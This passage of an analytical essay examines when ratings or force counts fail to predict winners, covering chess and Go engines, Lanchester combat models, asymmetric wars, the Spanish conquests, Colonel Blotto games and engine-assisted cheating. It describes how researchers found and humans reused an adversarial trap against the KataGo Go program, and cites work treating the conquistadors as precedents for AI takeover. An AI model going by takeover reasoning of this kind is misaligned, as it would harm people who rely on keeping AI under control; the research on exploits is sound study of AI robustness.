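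In a reply to the essay, a commenter explains why Stockfish's developers haven't fixed this weakness. They accept a change only if it passes a series of games between versions of the program, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought someone could easily build a slightly weaker Stockfish that handles fortresses. Improving average strength is sensible, but it can also let a weakness survive for years. Another commenter suspected a deeper flaw, pointing to composed problems a couple of hundred moves long that humans can solve because every move is forced, while engines get lost in the alternatives.

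The essay mainly argues that Stockfish can have gaps like this and still easily beat every human. This is convincing for fortresses, because a player has to reach one first, and most people who play Stockfish on equal terms are losing long before then. Even a player who reaches a fortress only gets a draw. KataGo's weakness is much worse, because an opponent can steer towards a ring from the opening and wins the game when the trap works.

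But it doesn't follow that every gap is harmless. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, anyone exploiting it in this way. Until 2022, anyone could have said that KataGo had a few oddities and still beat every human. Wang and colleagues left open whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable. Stockfish's long record of wins is good evidence that it will beat people who play normal chess, but much weaker evidence that it will beat someone who has used years of computing time to look for a trap.

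### Allowing for weaknesses in a forecast

The attackers in Go had several advantages that weaker parties often lack. They could try as often as they liked, and losing used up only computing time. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told reporters that the search had taken over a million games, according to Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. They could also run KataGo's network themselves and start against its older versions, which were easier to beat. KataGo also didn't learn from its defeats, so the program on KGS kept losing to the same trap. A professional who lost a big ring of stones that way would probably watch for the trap in the next game.

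Once somebody has found a weakness, other people can exploit it with far fewer advantages than the finder had. Pelrine needed only game records, some practice and an opponent that was similar to the one in the records and didn't change. Retraining KataGo stopped the original attack, and the later attackers won because each new version was again frozen while they practised against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change the program while the attacker is still learning, but they didn't test any.

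Ratings give the wrong answer if the weaker side has a working exploit. A forecaster can allow for this possibility with the correction that Ord and colleagues give for a calculation that may be wrong.

Suppose the ratings imply that an amateur has a one-in-a-million chance of beating a Go program, and the forecaster thinks one in 1,000 such amateurs knows a trap that wins 14 games out of 15. The amateur's overall chance is then about 1 in 1,100, nearly all of it from the trap. Finding out whether the amateur has studied Pelrine's games would change the forecast greatly.

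A forecaster should give a working exploit a tiny probability if a stranger who has never seen the program plays it once. The probability should be much larger if the opponent has a copy of the program and a year to practise, and larger still if someone has published a trap that works on similar programs. If the developers have fixed that trap, the forecaster can lower the estimate for people who only know the old version, but should lower it only slightly for a team that can train a new attacker.

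The possibility of an exploit also changes what we should infer from an upset. If we go by ratings alone, an amateur who beats the program was extremely lucky and will almost certainly lose the next game. With the numbers above, a single win raises the probability that the amateur knows a trap from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, so the forecaster should give the amateur about a 93 percent chance of winning the next game too.

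## How well measured strength predicts the winner in war

Chess players and Go programs get their ratings from their results, often over thousands of games. No army has a record like that, so people who forecast wars usually estimate strength by counting soldiers, weapons and population. The side far ahead on these counts usually wins, but upsets are much more common than in games between a chess engine and an amateur.

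### Lanchester's square law

In the early twentieth century, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a model that predicts how a battle ends without predicting any manoeuvres. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains how it works. Suppose a red army has R fighters left and a green army has G. Each red fighter puts *r* green fighters out of action per minute, and each green fighter puts *g* red fighters out of action. Then:

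change in R per minute = −g × G

change in G per minute = −r × R

Dividing one equation by the other removes time. Integrating the result shows that the following quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

r × R² − g × G²

If this is positive at the start, R can never reach zero, so red wins. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law".

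Suppose that 1,000 fighters meet 500 equally effective ones. The difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes is 1,000,000 − 250,000 = 750,000. When the smaller army has nobody left, the square of the number of survivors in the larger army must still be 750,000, so about 866 survive. The larger army loses about 134 fighters while destroying 500.

In this model, a larger army has more people shooting, and each loss is a smaller share of its total. If 1,000 fighters meet 500, and each fighter puts one enemy out of action every 100 minutes, the larger army removes 10 enemies in the first minute, or 2 percent of the smaller army. The smaller army removes 5, or 0.5 percent of the larger one. The smaller army's fighters would therefore have to be four times as effective to make the battle even. If they are only three times as effective, they lose, and 500 of the larger army's 1,000 fighters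 survive.

Fighting strength is as decisive as possible here, because the side with more of it always wins, however small its lead. But the calculation assumes that everybody fights at once and aims at particular enemies. The table shows what happens to the same two armies under other assumptions, when the 500 are three times as effective as the 1,000.

| How they fight | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
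| Everybody at once, with aimed fire | the 1,000 | 500 |
| The 500 meet two groups of 500, one after the other | the 500 | 289 |
| Both sides fire into equal areas without aiming | the 500 | 167 |

Extra soldiers add less strength in the last case because they also give the enemy's shells more targets, so fighting strength is proportional to an army's numbers instead of their square. MacKay chose the two-to-one and three-to-one ratios to resemble Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. A forecaster who knew both ratios exactly could still predict the wrong winner by misjudging how the armies would fight.

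### The law against real battles

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis in which the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in data from the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. But the linear version accounts for 90 percent and a logarithmic one for 94 percent, so the battle is weak evidence for the square law in particular. These analyses also estimate each side's effectiveness from the battle itself, which nobody could have done beforehand.

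Researchers who compared the basic laws with two weeks of daily casualties at Kursk found no good match, even when they split the battle into phases. Each side's effectiveness seemed to change during the fighting, perhaps because of terrain and new tactics. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) puts more weight on chance, which can make a particular battle end differently from any simulation of it.

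MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fit. The model describes constant slaughter without tactics, and armies in that situation are unlikely to keep accurate daily records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller engagements.

A more flexible version raises an army's numbers to a power estimated from data. The power is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. (MacKay prints 0 for the linear law, but his own formula gives 1.) One analysis of many battles implies a power of 0.7, at which an army half the size of its opponent would need to be only 1.6 times as effective to match it, rather than four times as under the square law. Other battles give very different values, and MacKay concludes that this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle. He still thinks it is useful for teaching because it makes people think about the conditions in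 which armies fight.

### National resources and disputes between states

Political scientists who study whole conflicts usually measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. The capability ratio is one country's score divided by the sum of both countries' scores, so a country with three times its opponent's score has a ratio of 0.75.

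Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better.

The counts therefore contain useful information that the standard formula loses. But a measure that improves forecasts ten times as much as the capability ratio may still help only modestly. If the ratio removed 1 percent of a forecaster's errors, for example, the better measure would remove 10 percent.

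Disputes are also a hard test for any measure of strength, because a government that expects to lose may give in before a dispute begins. The disputes that do occur are therefore more often ones where the weaker side sees some chance of success. Chess tournaments have less of this problem, because players must face whomever they are paired with, including opponents they expect to lose to.

### How often the stronger side wins a war

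Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked only at wars between very unequal sides. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept only the wars in which the halved figure was at least five times the weaker side's, so the stronger side's full figure was at least ten times as large.

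The required gap is smaller than it sounds because the measure multiplies population by armed forces. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers just qualifies. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1 after halving.

His list contains 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, and 196 of them have a recorded outcome. The stronger side won 139 of those 196, or 71 percent. In chess, a lead of about 155 rating points gives the same expected score. The stronger side also won less often over time, according to a count of the wars in his appendix.

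| Wars that began in | Wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

Arreguín-Toft counts these failures as victories for the weaker side, even when the war ended in a stalemate, as in Korea, or was still going on. A chess rating would give each player half a point for a draw, so counting stalemates as full victories makes the weaker sides look somewhat more successful than they were. That doesn't necessarily explain the large rise in their victories. A forecaster who had learned from nineteenth-century wars to back the stronger side would have been wrong about half the time after 1950.

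### Same and opposite approaches

Arreguín-Toft explains these results by how the two sides fight. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its armed forces, while an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will. For the weaker side, an indirect approach means guerrilla warfare, in which small forces avoid open battle and wear the enemy down. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians.

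If both sides use the same approach, he expects the stronger one to win quickly, because nothing prevents it from using its advantage. If they use opposite approaches, he expects the weaker side to avoid the enemy's strength and drag the war out. Guerrillas can frustrate an army that is looking for a battle, but they need places to hide and people to feed and inform them. A stronger side that is willing to attack the population can take these away.

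The results fit this pattern. The stronger side won 76 percent of same-approach wars, while the weaker side won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. But there were only 22 opposite-approach wars, and the weaker side won 14 of them. If we treat these wars as independent, the weaker side's true win rate could be anywhere between about 43 and 80 percent.

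A *New Yorker* article quoted in *How David Beats Goliath* presents the figure as the success rate of underdogs who choose an unconventional strategy. This is wrong because the category depends on both sides' strategies. For example, guerrillas whose enemy resorts to barbarism belong in the same-approach group, and Arreguín-Toft expects them to lose.

He also uses his theory to explain why weaker sides became more successful. Opposite-approach wars rose from 6 percent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950. This can only be part of the explanation, because the weaker side also won more often in the same-approach wars in his appendix. It won 23 of 117 (20 percent) before 1950 and 12 of 30 (40 percent) afterwards.

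### Problems with the coding

Deciding which approach each side used takes judgement, and knowing who won could influence that judgement. One blogger in *How David Beats Goliath* wanted several people to classify the wars independently, without knowing what the study was testing.

Some of Arreguín-Toft's rules make this problem worse. He classifies a bombing campaign that kills civilians as barbarism if the attacker continues after damage assessments have cast doubt on whether the bombing works. Successful campaigns are therefore less likely than failing ones to count as barbarism, which favours his prediction that indirect attacks on a direct defence will fail.

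When the sides changed their approaches during a war, he classified the war by the last combination. The South African War of 1899–1902 counts as a same-approach war because it ended with guerrillas fighting a British army that was putting civilians in concentration camps. He argues that his simplifications make the test harder for his theory, since a strong state has more resources for recovering from a bad strategy. But a forecaster in 1899 couldn't have known how the war would be fought three years later, so the rule may help explain a result without helping to predict it.

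Vietnam shows how uncertain the categories can be. According to a footnote in the paper, Arreguín-Toft classified it as an opposite-approach war, but the appendix lists it as a same-approach one. Moving it to the other group would change the percentages by less than two points. The appendix also puts the French war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the same-approach group, so two famous guerrilla successes count against the theory.

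Souva (2007), in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the later book, raises the more basic objection that armies don't choose strategies at random. Their choices probably depend on geography, technology, their system of government and their leaders, all of which can also affect who wins. If guerrilla war appeals mainly to people with mountains to hide in, the mountains may explain some of their success. Souva also points out that the book reports only the combined results for matching and opposite strategies, so readers can't tell how often guerrilla warfare failed.

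The evidence supports giving a weaker side a better chance of winning if it can avoid open battle for years, but it doesn't show that any weak army would win 63 percent of its wars by switching to guerrilla tactics.

### Outlasting the stronger side's will

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered another explanation in his 1975 article "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars". Arreguín-Toft summarizes it as follows.

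1. A much stronger country usually doesn't need to win in order to survive, while its opponent may.
2. The stronger country therefore cares less about the war.
3. As casualties and delays add up, voters or rival politicians put pressure on its leaders to stop.
4. The leaders withdraw, even though their army could have continued.

On this account, the weaker side wins by outlasting the stronger side's will to fight rather than by destroying its army. The American war in Vietnam is Mack's best example. Arreguín-Toft thinks American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the war continued for four more years and the United States withdrew. North Vietnam's leaders expected American public opinion to force a withdrawal and were prepared to wait.

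Arreguín-Toft doubts that we can infer how much a country cares about winning a war from how strong it is. American leaders came to believe their credibility depended on South Vietnam. Britain fought two small republics in southern Africa because it thought control of the Cape protected the route to India, and that losing India would threaten the empire. Mack's argument also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end in weeks, before anyone tires of them, or why weaker sides have won more often since 1950.

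The two explanations are compatible. Arreguín-Toft accepts that political pressure drove the United States out of Vietnam, but he thinks such pressure matters only when victory takes longer than people expected. A large advantage can add to the pressure by encouraging leaders to promise a quick win. Counting soldiers doesn't measure how many years a country will keep them fighting.

### The Spanish conquests

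Predicting the winner from soldier counts would have failed even more clearly in Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and later defeated the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, while an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

Better weapons can't explain this under the square law. Cortés's 500 soldiers would have had to be 40,000 times as effective as their opponents to defeat an army of 100,000. Superior weapons count for more in a situation MacKay describes, where the smaller army can always find targets but the larger one can't bring its numbers to bear, so each extra soldier in the larger army adds little. Suppose 500 fighters face 10,000 and are 100 times as effective. Under the square law they lose, and 8,660 of their opponents survive. In MacKay's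 situation, only about 820 of the 10,000 are left when the smaller army has lost half its fighters, and the smaller army should then win even under the square law. Pizarro's attack took place in an enclosed square, where most of the Inca army couldn't take part.

Many historians credit the Spanish victories more to allies and disease than to weapons. Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, joined Cortés, and so did some of the empire's own subjects. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, killing hundreds. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new ruler. Cortés besieged the city in 1521 with tens of thousands of Native soldiers. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many of the people he had defeated were willing to help the Spaniards.

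In 1519, a forecast based on numbers would have strongly favoured the Aztecs over Cortés. By 1521 he led a large coalition against a city that had lost many of its people and allies, so his victory was much less surprising. To predict it in 1519, a forecaster would have needed to know how many of the empire's neighbours and subjects were ready to turn against it.

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, treats the conquests as possible precedents for an AI takeover. The third case is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean. People there had long lived with many of the same diseases as Europeans, so disease can't fully explain such conquests. Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian, hadn't studied the cases in detail when he wrote it, and can't prove anything about AI from them.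 In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

These cases are famous because the small force won, so we can't use them to estimate how often small forces win. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived the expedition. The surviving accounts can also mislead. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the conquered people. These writers also had a reason to exaggerate the size of the armies the Spanish defeated.

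### Why strength is hard to measure in war

Even adding up one army's weapons is difficult. MacKay gives the example of an army with 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, with each tank worth 30 soldiers. The enemy has only 1,020 units to destroy, so the square law should use 1,020 units with a higher average effectiveness. Counting the army as 1,600 soldiers and squaring that total overstates its fighting strength by 57 percent.

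A headcount also doesn't show how an army should divide its people between fighting and support. Drivers, mechanics and medics make other soldiers more effective. In one of MacKay's models, where a fighter's effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of support troops per fighter, an army does best with half its people in support. Two armies of equal size could therefore differ greatly in strength if one has too few people bringing up ammunition.

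National totals have a similar problem. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure called surplus domestic product, which is a country's total output minus what its people need for bare subsistence. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year and subsistence costs $700 per person. If one has 100 million people and the other has 10 million, the larger looks ten times as strong when measured by population. But it has only $30 billion left after subsistence, while the smaller has $93 billion, some of which it could spend on a war.

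Resources also have to reach the battlefield. In *The Deficiency of Disparity*, Steinback and Childs (2023) discuss the Russo-Japanese War, the recent war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine as cases in which a weaker power won or forced a stalemate. They stress the importance of projecting power, or using military force far from home. In 1904 Russia had a much larger army than Japan, but it had to send men and supplies thousands of kilometres to Manchuria along a mostly single-track railway.

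We could avoid these problems by estimating strength from results, as chess federations do. *Modeling "Effectiveness" in International Relations* proposes this for states, using a Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo formula, to estimate each state's hidden ability from the conflicts it has won and lost. But there is much less data on wars than on chess. Sonas had 1.54 million chess games from about three years, while Arreguín-Toft found 197 very unequal wars in two centuries. States also change much more between wars than most chess players do between games. France's victories under Napoleon would have been a poor predictor of how its army would do against Germany in 1940.

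## When the weaker side chooses the goal, the tools or the rules

Mack and Arreguín-Toft argue that upsets in war happen when the weaker side avoids the kind of contest it would lose. A chess player can't do this in the middle of a tournament game, because the contest is fixed. When it isn't fixed, a forecaster also has to ask what the weaker side can change and how much each change would help, which we can calculate with simple models.

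### Settling for less than a win

In Glickman's model, a chess player rated 1100 has about a 1 percent chance of beating a player rated 1900 and a 6 percent chance of drawing. If the weaker player needs only a draw, perhaps to win a team match, the chance of success rises from about 1 percent to 7 percent, although neither player's skill has changed.

Aiming for at least a draw helps more where draws are common. In Milvang's figures, a player rated 1700 beats one rated 1900 in 12 percent of games and at least draws in 32 percent. A 2300 player beats a 2500 player in 7 percent of games and at least draws in 40 percent. Chess organizers use this effect in the Armageddon tie-break, where a draw counts as a win for Black and White gets more time in return.

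In war, a weaker side may aim to inflict more losses than its opponent will accept. Under Lanchester's square law, an army of 1,000 destroys an army of 500 equally effective fighters and loses about 134 of its own. But if the larger army's government will withdraw once 100 of its fighters are lost, the smaller army achieves its goal with about 245 fighters left. By then it has lost about 255, so the plan works only if it is willing to lose about half its fighters to remove a tenth of the enemy's.

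The weaker side can also win by surviving if the stronger side won't stay forever. If the stronger side has a 20 percent chance each year of defeating it, the weaker side has a 51 percent chance of lasting three years but only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the stronger side is prepared to stay, as well as how the two armies compare.

### Shorter matches and more luck

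A weaker side that can choose the rules should usually ask for a short match. The table shows how likely a player who wins 40 percent of games is to win a match of each length, assuming no draws.

| Games in the match | Weaker player's chance of winning it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 7 | 29% |
| 21 | 17% |
| 101 | 2% |

Adding luck also helps. Suppose the organizers settle a fraction *c* of games by tossing a coin, and the weaker player wins a fraction *p* of the rest. The weaker player then wins

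c/2 + (1 − c) × p

of all games. If *p* is 0.01 and the organizers toss a coin for one game in ten, the weaker player's chance rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent.

Under this formula, the weaker player never wins more than half the games, however much luck the organizers add. To become the favourite, the weaker player needs something else, such as a different game. A poker player who would lose every chess game to Stockfish would be the favourite at poker, which Stockfish can't play.

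### How to be weaker in every game and still be the favourite

A weaker player can sometimes become the favourite by adjusting to the score, without changing the game. Anselmi and Gaujal (2026), in *Can a Weaker Player Win?*, give the example of a chess match in which the weaker player can choose between two styles and loses more often than she wins with either.

| Style | Wins | Draws | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
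| Attack | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Defence | 10% | 75% | 15% |

She proposes a match of two games. If she chooses her style for each game in advance, she is the underdog whatever she chooses. For example, if she attacks in both games, she wins the match 20 percent of the time and loses it 30 percent. Instead, she attacks in the first game, then defends in the second if she won and attacks again if she lost.

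- She wins the match if she wins the first game and then wins or draws the second. The probability is 0.45 × (0.10 + 0.75), or 38 percent.
- She loses the match if she loses both attacking games. The probability is 0.55 × 0.55, or 30 percent.
- Otherwise each player wins one game and the match is drawn, which happens 32 percent of the time.

She is now the favourite, although she averages 0.91 points out of 2, fewer than her opponent. All her match losses are 2–0, but most of her wins are 1.5–0.5. The match result ignores the margin, so this pattern helps her. The ratings correctly predict her points in each game, but a forecaster who used them alone would name the wrong favourite for the match.

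The strength gap in this example is small. By the Elo formula, she is about 35 points weaker when she attacks and 17 points weaker when she defends. Anselmi and Gaujal prove that switching styles can't make a weaker player the favourite if her defence loses at least as often as her attack wins. An amateur playing Stockfish almost never wins by attacking and nearly always loses by defending, so switching can't make the amateur the favourite.

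It also fails in a long match. On average, either style puts the player at least 0.05 games further behind with each game, so after 1,000 games she would expect to be at least 50 behind, too far to recover by good timing. In general, if both styles lose on average, the chance of losing the match approaches 100 percent as the match gets longer. The best length depends on how often each style wins, draws and loses. Anselmi and Gaujal find that it is 32 games when the attack wins 49 percent of games and loses 51, and the defence wins 2 percent, draws 95 and loses 3. At that length, the player's chance of winning the match is 45 percentage points higher than her chance of losing it.

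A perfectly safe defence changes this. Suppose she can force a draw whenever she likes, while her attack still wins 45 percent of games and loses 55. She attacks until she is one game ahead and then draws the rest. In a long enough match, her chance of getting ahead at some point is 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent. This plan makes her the favourite as long as her attack wins more than half as often as it loses. If her attacking games never end in draws, that allows a gap of up to about 120 Elo points. A much weaker player would do better to draw every game and settle for a drawn match.

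In all of these calculations, the stronger player uses one style throughout. A real opponent who lost the first game of two would probably take more risks in the second, and might not have agreed to such a short match.

### Random play as protection

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a weaker player can prevent a stronger one from gaining anything by skill. Suppose an expert is very good at spotting patterns in people's choices, and the weaker player rolls a die, playing rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4, and scissors on 5 or 6. If the expert plays rock, the weaker player wins with paper, ties with rock and loses with scissors, each a third of the time. The odds are the same if the expert plays paper or scissors. If a win counts as one point and a tie as half a point, the weaker player's expected score is 0.5 whatever the expert does.

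Knowing that the weaker player is rolling a die, and even the exact probabilities, doesn't help the expert. The protection fails only if the expert can predict the die or see the weaker player's hand first. The drawback is that the weaker player would also average exactly 0.5 against a beginner who played rock every time.

Random play worked very badly for RandomBlue, the program that picks chess moves at random from an amateur's guesses, because many chess moves lose the game. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, all three choices are equally good. To randomize well, a player has to know which choices to include and how often to use each one.

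The rules also limit how much randomizing can achieve. If ties in rock-paper-scissors counted as wins for the expert, the die would still make the expert's skill useless, but the weaker player would win only one game in three. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has an average result that each side can guarantee by randomizing correctly. That average can still heavily favour one side.

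### Adding battlefields in the Colonel Blotto game

The Colonel Blotto game shows how a weaker side can combine randomness with a change of rules. Two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. In the standard version, each player tries to win as many battlefields as possible.

Suppose the weaker player has 10 units, the stronger has 100, and the stronger wins ties. If there are 10 battlefields, the stronger player can send 10 units to each. The weaker player can at best tie on one battlefield, so it wins none.

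With 20 battlefields, the stronger player can place an average of only 5 units on each. The weaker player chooses two battlefields at random and splits its 10 units between them at a random point. We can calculate how well this strategy works on *n* battlefields.

1. The chance that the weaker player picks a particular battlefield is 2/*n*.
2. If it does, the number of units it sends there is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. If the stronger player has *x* units there, up to 10, the weaker player beats them with probability 1 − *x*/10.
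3. The chance of winning that battlefield is therefore (2/*n*) × (1 − *x*/10).
4. Adding this up over all the battlefields, where the *x*'s add up to 100, gives 2 − 20/*n* battlefields on average.

On 20 battlefields this is exactly 1, or a twentieth of them, however the stronger player arranges its forces. (Sending more than 10 units to one battlefield only wastes them.) The stronger player can also randomize to stop the weaker one from doing any better. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to his 2006 solution of the game, gives the weaker player's share in this range as

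2/n − 2B/(n²A)

where *A* is the weaker player's force and *B* is the stronger player's. With 10 and 100 units, this agrees with the calculation above. Above 20 battlefields, the weaker player spreads its units more widely, and its share stays at half the ratio of its forces to its opponent's, or 5 percent.

In the last column of this table, the weaker player instead needs to win only one battlefield, so it sends all 10 units to one chosen at random. The stronger player can put 10 units on each of at most 10 battlefields, so the attack succeeds if it lands on any other battlefield.

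| Battlefields | Average number the weaker player wins | Share | Chance of winning at least one, sending everything to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0.18 | 1.7% | at least 9% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 4.4% | at least 33% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | at least 50% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | at least 75% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | at least 90% |

The last column applies to a smuggler who has to get one boat past the coastguard. With a tenth of the coastguard's resources and 100 possible landing places, the smuggler is a strong favourite. An army that needs to win most of the battlefields is in a much worse position. If the weaker player had to win 11 of the 20 battlefields here, the stronger one could send 5 units to each, and the weaker player could beat 5 units in only one place. The economists Klumpp and Konrad study a version in which the first player to win a set number of battles wins the contest.

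Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, let the players add battlefields before they place their forces. The weaker player adds some if the gap in resources is large enough, and the stronger player never does. In the table, a player with a tenth of the opponent's forces wins nothing when there are 10 battlefields and 5 percent of them when there are 20. A player with half the opponent's forces has no reason to add any, because it wins a quarter of the battlefields when there are 10 and adding more wouldn't increase that share.

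People play the game roughly as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), a laboratory study, players with fewer resources left some battlefields empty at random, while players with more sent something to every battlefield. The study also tested a version in which the larger force doesn't always win. If each side's chance of winning a battlefield is proportional to the force it sends, and both spread their forces evenly, a player with 10 units against 100 wins an average of one battlefield in 11, or 9 percent, however many battlefields there are. This player therefore gains more from luck than from extra battlefields.

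These results assume that forces can be divided into any amounts, but real forces often come in whole units, such as ships. Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) gives formulas for many cases of the whole-unit version, but not for 10 units against 100 on 11 or 15 battlefields. The standard game also assumes that unused forces are worthless, so both players always commit everything. Roberson and Dmitriy Kvasov studied a version in which players can benefit from holding forces back, and found that the solution changes once the gap in resources is large enough. A stronger side with other uses for its army might then leave some battlefields to the weaker one.

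### Borrowing a few moves from an engine

A weaker side can also look for better tools, such as information. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) finds conditions in a related game under which a better-informed player has the advantage despite having fewer resources. It also covers the case where a weaker player can spend part of its budget on information.

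Chess lets us measure the value of a tool more directly. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied a player who cheats by getting a few moves from a strong engine. He set two copies of Stockfish to play at a rating of 1500. A third copy, set to 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Each score below is White's average over a million games. Without help, White scored 0.515.

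| Engine moves allowed | Random timing | Used when the gain is large enough | Used after comparing with later chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

By the Elo formula, one well-timed engine move is worth about 140 rating points and two are worth about 255. One engine move at a random time is worth nothing, and five at random times add only about 50 points. In most positions, the 1500 player's own move is nearly as good as the engine's, or the improvement is too small for such a weak player to use.

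In the third column, the engine intervenes when its move would improve White's expected score by more than a set amount, about 0.2 when only one move is allowed. The method in the last column also estimates whether a better opportunity is likely to come later. Both methods require the engine to study the game on every turn, even though it intervenes only once or twice.

People would probably gain less than the programs did. When White's expected score at move 30 was 0.75, programs rated 1500 then averaged 0.81, but Lichess players with similar ratings averaged 0.64. Keren therefore suggests a cautious estimate of 0.63 for a person given one engine move, a gain of about 80 rating points.

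The opponent in this experiment was no stronger than the cheat and had no help. We don't know how much one or two engine moves would help against a far stronger player. If we simply add 255 points to the rating of a 1500 player facing a 2500-rated grandmaster, the expected score rises from 0.003 to 0.014, or about one extra point in 100 games. Even this may be too optimistic, because the grandmaster would have more than 30 other moves in which to punish the player's mistakes.

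### When everyone has an engine

A player who takes every move from Stockfish is as strong as Stockfish, however weak the player is alone. Some competitions allow this, such as the 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess, where players could consult any person or program. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who were also using engines. Neither amateur was rated above 1700. They seem to have been better at running several engines and deciding which to trust, but one tournament is too little evidence to rule out luck. Engines were also far weaker in 2005 than they are now, so people had more to add.

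Correspondence chess has a longer record. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. In the final of the 17th world championship, which ended in 2007, the top 14 players drew 64 percent of their games (standings in *17th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*). In the final of the 27th, which ended in 2014, the top 13 drew 91 percent (standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*). These figures leave out the players at the bottom, who may have lost more often.

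Wins have become even rarer since then. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022, with two more wins than losses, whereas Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, with 12 more. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards writes that one of his wins came from a clerical error and that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win. According to a post in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, only the last-placed finalist in Edwards's championship won or lost more than two games, and some of that player's losses ended in level positions.

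Ten players shared the title in the 33rd championship, which ended in 2025. Commenters in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) had counted nine wins by December 2023, after the death of Aleksandr Dronov, one of the finalists. Some of those wins may have resulted from his death rather than from the chess played.

Better play produces more draws even without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 percent of the games in the 1886 over-the-board world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 percent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Modern players make fewer mistakes, and engines remove most of the remaining ones.

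In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) says it is a fantasy that anyone with a laptop could draw with a correspondence champion, and he challenges people to prove him wrong. He attributes the draws to a huge investment of human time as well as to Stockfish, and describes strong sacrifices that an engine recognized only after he made it examine them. The championship results can't show whether he is right, because every finalist had to qualify and knew how to work with engines. They do show that a gap between experts almost disappears when both have the same tools.

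Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final also shows how a rule can save a defender. Edwards thought he could force Osipov to advance a pawn, but not before the fifty-move rule would make the game a draw. He tried another plan instead, and Osipov drew.

With so many draws, tie-breaks can decide who advances. In one tournament with a 6,000-euro prize fund, the ICCF ranked the lower-rated player first if two players were still level after the standard tie-breaks. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), a final that ended in June 2026 had a similar rule and needed an additional tie-break. A lower-rated player in such a tournament can benefit from drawing every game.

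### Choosing the rules is also a contest

The main reply to these examples is that they give the weaker side a power it may not have. Both sides would like to choose the rules, and the stronger side may win that contest too. If *c* is the probability that the weaker side gets its way, then

P(weaker side wins) = c × P(it wins under its own rules) + (1 − c) × P(it wins under the other side's rules)

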